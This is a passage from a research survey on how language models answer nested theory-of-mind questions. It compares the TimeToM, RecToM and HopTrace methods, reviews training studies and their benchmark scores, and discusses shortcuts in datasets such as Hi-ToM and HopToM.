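To find where Ben thinks Ann thinks the key is, a reader needs Ben's version of events and then Ann's version within it. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method from 2024, TimeToM, which numbers the sentences of a story as points in time and builds a timeline of beliefs for each character. For a nested question, TimeToM finds the times that both characters could observe and asks a first-order question about that period. This works when each character knows what the other has seen. In the key story it gives "box", because Ann and Ben both saw the move to the box and the method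 doesn't account for Ben not seeing Ann at the window.

Lei and colleagues' own method, RecToM, builds one person's version of the story inside another's. The model turns each sentence into simple facts, such as "the key is in the drawer" or "Ann is in the room", and a program tracks which facts currently hold. The model then marks what the outermost person could observe. When that person could not observe the situation, the method keeps what they last knew. The model builds the next person's version from the resulting story.

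Ben's version of the key story contains neither Carl nor Ann at the window. In his version, Ann has left the room when the key goes into the box, so the story as he thinks she knows it ends with the key in the drawer. The nested question is now a simple question about where the key is in that story, and the model answers it correctly.

On 80 second-order questions from Hi-ToM, GPT-5.4 scored 60% with step-by-step prompting, 90% with TimeToM and 100% with RecToM. Gemma 4, a small open model, rose from 65% to 100% with RecToM but fell to 60% with TimeToM. GPT-5.4 used about 600 tokens (the word pieces that models process) per Hi-ToM question with step-by-step prompting, but 3,000 with TimeToM and 6,600 with RecToM.

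Lei and colleagues also removed parts of RecToM. When they replaced the running facts with a list of the events each person had observed, GPT-5.4's overall Hi-ToM score fell from 100% to 93%, and Gemma's fell from 99.5% to 88%. When the model updated the facts itself, scores fell by at most 1.5 points. The models could apply the update rule, but they did worse when they had to work out from a list of events what a person last knew.

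A perfect score on Hi-ToM is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the task description states who can observe what, and a single event is enough to answer 60% of the second-order questions. You et al. ran RecToM on HopToM, their test in which each layer needs its own event. Gemini 3 Flash, which Lei et al. had also tested, scored 61% on the second-order questions, compared with 97.5% on Hi-ToM. You et al. adapted the prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

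### HopTrace: the model writes a record and a program answers

You and colleagues' own method, HopTrace, divides the work differently. The model reads the story once and writes a record for each event that changes what someone believes or what someone thinks another person believes. A program then answers every question from those records. These would be the correct records for the key story:

| Record | Location | Who knew about it | Whose own belief changes |
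|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer | Ann and Ben, each aware of the other | Ann and Ben |
| 2 | Box | Ben, and Ann, who sees Ben without his knowing | Ann and Ben |
| 3 | Shelf | Carl | Carl |

You and colleagues would write the one-way knowledge in record 2 as Ann → Ben, meaning that Ann knows Ben has the information but Ben does not know that Ann has it.

To find where Ben thinks Ann thinks the key is, the program makes one search for each layer:

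1. It looks for the latest record that changed Ben's own belief. This is record 2, so Ben thinks the key is in the box.
2. It starts again from the end of the story and looks for the latest record in which Ben knows that Ann has the information. Record 3 involves neither of them. In record 2, the arrow points the wrong way. In record 1 they were together, so the answer is "drawer".

The arrow in record 2 points the right way for the reverse question, "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the key is?", and the program answers "box".

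You and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and measured the average loss for four models on 900 questions about written narratives:

- **Keeping only a flat list of who knew about each event cost 23.5 points.** In the key story, record 2 would list Ann and Ben without the arrow, and the program would wrongly answer "box".
- **Chaining first-order searches cost 39.9 points.** Here the program finds the latest event that changed Ben's belief and then looks back from that point for the latest event that changed Ann's. Ben's move changed both, so the answer is again "box".
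- **Having the model apply the search rules cost 20.4 points.** GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 lost little, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 29.2%, from a little over 70% each.

The first two losses show that nested questions depend on who knew about whom, and that correct first-order answers are not enough to answer them. The third loss differed between the models. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could infer a belief from a record almost as reliably as a program, which counts against the idea that strong models cannot make that inference. The two weaker models often failed to make it, even when they were given the records.

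You and colleagues then gave the program correct records for 90 questions, nine from each of the test's ten plots. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%, so every error on those questions came from the records the models had written. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers planned who would know what before they wrote the stories, and the program's rules follow the same scheme. The experiment also only partly tests the second column of predictions, since a program rather than a model read the correct records.

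### The smallest gains come at second order

The next table gives average scores, in percent, for the same four models on HopToM's narratives. There are 100 certified questions at each order.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
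| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

HopTrace more than doubles the step-by-step score at fifth order. At second order, it adds only five points and does no better than TimeToM. The two strongest models score lower with HopTrace than with TimeToM. GPT-6 Sol scored 70% rather than 83%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65% rather than 75%.

HopTrace still uses far fewer model calls and tokens than the other two methods. It answers all nine questions about a story in one call, using about 4,200 tokens. TimeToM makes about 34 calls and uses 86,000 tokens for just the five questions with full effective order, and RecToM makes about 32 calls and uses 165,000 tokens.

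HopTrace's second-order errors very probably come from the records, since the program follows its rules exactly. The models usually record whose own belief an event changed, as the first-order score of 91.8% shows. They seem to have more trouble recording who knew that someone else had seen the event. Results from Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, support this. It gained much less from HopTrace than Gemma did, and its records often left out one-way observation or a person's mistaken belief that someone else had seen an event.

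If so, much of the apparent difficulty with nested belief may be difficulty with nested perception. A model can correctly identify that Ann saw the move to the box but miss that Ben doesn't know she saw it. The view that models can track who saw what would then hold for single observers, but not for what one person knows about another's observations. The notation may also cause some of the difficulty, because the model has to fit secret watching, lies and mistaken assumptions into one compact format.

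The same records produce better answers at fifth order, probably because these answers depend on events early in the stories. More of the characters may have been together then, which would make the events easy to record.

HopTrace also removes the advantage that models had on HopToM's controls under direct prompting. With HopTrace, the averages from second to fifth order were 67.8% on the controls and 72.8% on the certified questions. This would be expected if the controls are easier because they offer shortcuts, since the program doesn't use them.

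### Long reasoning helps without adding information

Extended thinking gives a model no new facts about the story, but it raised the four models' average score under direct prompting from 20.0% to 60.5% on HopToM's fourth-order questions and from 21.9% to 57.9% on the fifth-order ones. Reasoning first therefore eliminated about half of the failures at those depths. Using HopTrace, with the models writing their records in reasoning mode, raised the averages much further, to 83.2% and 85.8%.

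You et al. do not report reasoning-mode scores at second order. The closest substitute is step-by-step prompting, which scored 62.0% at second order, compared with 44.6% for direct answers. This comparison is rough because the direct score includes dialogues as well as narratives. At fourth order, extended thinking did far better than step-by-step prompting, and it may do so at second order too. The drop from first to second order could therefore be much smaller in reasoning mode than with direct answers, but this test does not show how much smaller.

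A gain from reasoning fits most of the explanations. A model might use the extra text to find the right event, to infer a belief from what someone saw, or to apply a belief it has already inferred to its answer. The gain mainly counts against the idea that flawed questions cause most of the errors, because longer reasoning would not correct a wrong official answer.

### Training on simpler questions

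Researchers can also train a model on first-order questions alone and see whether its second-order answers improve. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) did this with small networks that had no other training. The stories came from templates in which characters leave a room one by one and may move an object as they go. The networks answered nearly all first-order questions correctly. In the easiest setting, with four characters and three containers, they scored 78.7% at second order and 69.3% at third, while guessing would score 33.3%. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can progress to higher orders without other advanced skills.

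However, a network could score almost as well at second order by ignoring the inner character. Under the rules that generated the answers, a character who did not see another leave assumes that the other shares his or her own belief. In the easiest setting, this applies to two-thirds of the second-order questions. In the remaining third, the two characters' beliefs match by chance a third of the time. Always giving the outer character's own belief would therefore score

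2/3 + (1/3 × 1/3) = 7/9, or about 78%.

In the ten settings with five or six characters, networks of the same size scored below what this strategy would achieve. The largest networks, with about a billion parameters, did better and scored above 80%. But the strategy would score between 70% and 84%, depending on the setting, so the results don't establish that the networks represented one character's belief inside another's.

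The same problem appears in studies of pretrained models. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer and receives a reward if the answer is right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models on questions up to third order, and the best one answered 94.5% of fourth-order questions correctly. The score of a model with half a billion parameters rose from 24% to 86%. But in models with up to three billion parameters, the written reasoning became much shorter as scores rose. Supervised tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce correct answers without reasoning, worked about as well. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve such tests without tracking beliefs step by step.

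Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on different orders of Hi-ToM questions. The scores show the percentage it answered correctly:

| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
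| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

After training on the first three orders, the model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen, and worst on first-order ones. A model that had learned to nest beliefs would not show this pattern. The skill also failed to transfer to OpenToM, a set of longer stories written by a language model. Accuracy on its second-order questions about an object's location was 44% before training and between 39% and 46% after every combination of training sets.

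A simple rule may explain the reversed order. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that naming the object's location at the moment the outermost person leaves gives the right answer to 99% of third- and fourth-order Hi-ToM questions. That location is usually where the outermost person believes the object is, so training on Hi-ToM can reward a model for answering a shallower question. An audit by You and colleagues found such shortcuts in a smaller share of the questions. Zhong and colleagues also found belief questions more prone to these shortcuts than intention questions, which is some evidence against the view that intention questions are easier to guess.

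Zhong and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on OpenToM, where their audit had found no such rule. Reinforcement learning on first-order questions alone raised accuracy on second-order questions from 45.7% to 74.3%, while supervised tuning reached 65.3%. This is the best evidence that learning to attribute simple beliefs helps with nested ones, though a gap remains, since the same model scored 95% on first-order questions. The audit looked for simple rules and telltale words but did not check whether each layer of belief needed its own event, so some of the second-order questions may have been easier than they sound.

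Differences in training data seem to explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Training on ExploreToM, which fails Zhong and colleagues' audit, lowered the model's Hi-ToM score from 43.6% to about 35%. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised its ExploreToM score from 62% to 71%.

It may also help to have a model write down the link between what someone perceived and what that person will believe or do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes training that rewarded models for writing a short if–then rule before each correct answer. Across four tests, models trained this way averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for models trained to reason freely. Limiting the free reasoning to a similar length did not close the gap on Hi-ToM. The reward did not depend on whether the rule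 was true. The training and test questions also came from the same collections, so the gain may not carry over to other stories.

Zhong and colleagues also examined the mistakes their model still made after training. In about half of the genuine errors, the model had lost track of the relevant person or object, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. In about 15%, its written reasoning was correct but it still chose the wrong option. One would expect this last kind of error from a model that has the right belief but bases its answer on something else, but these errors were a small minority.
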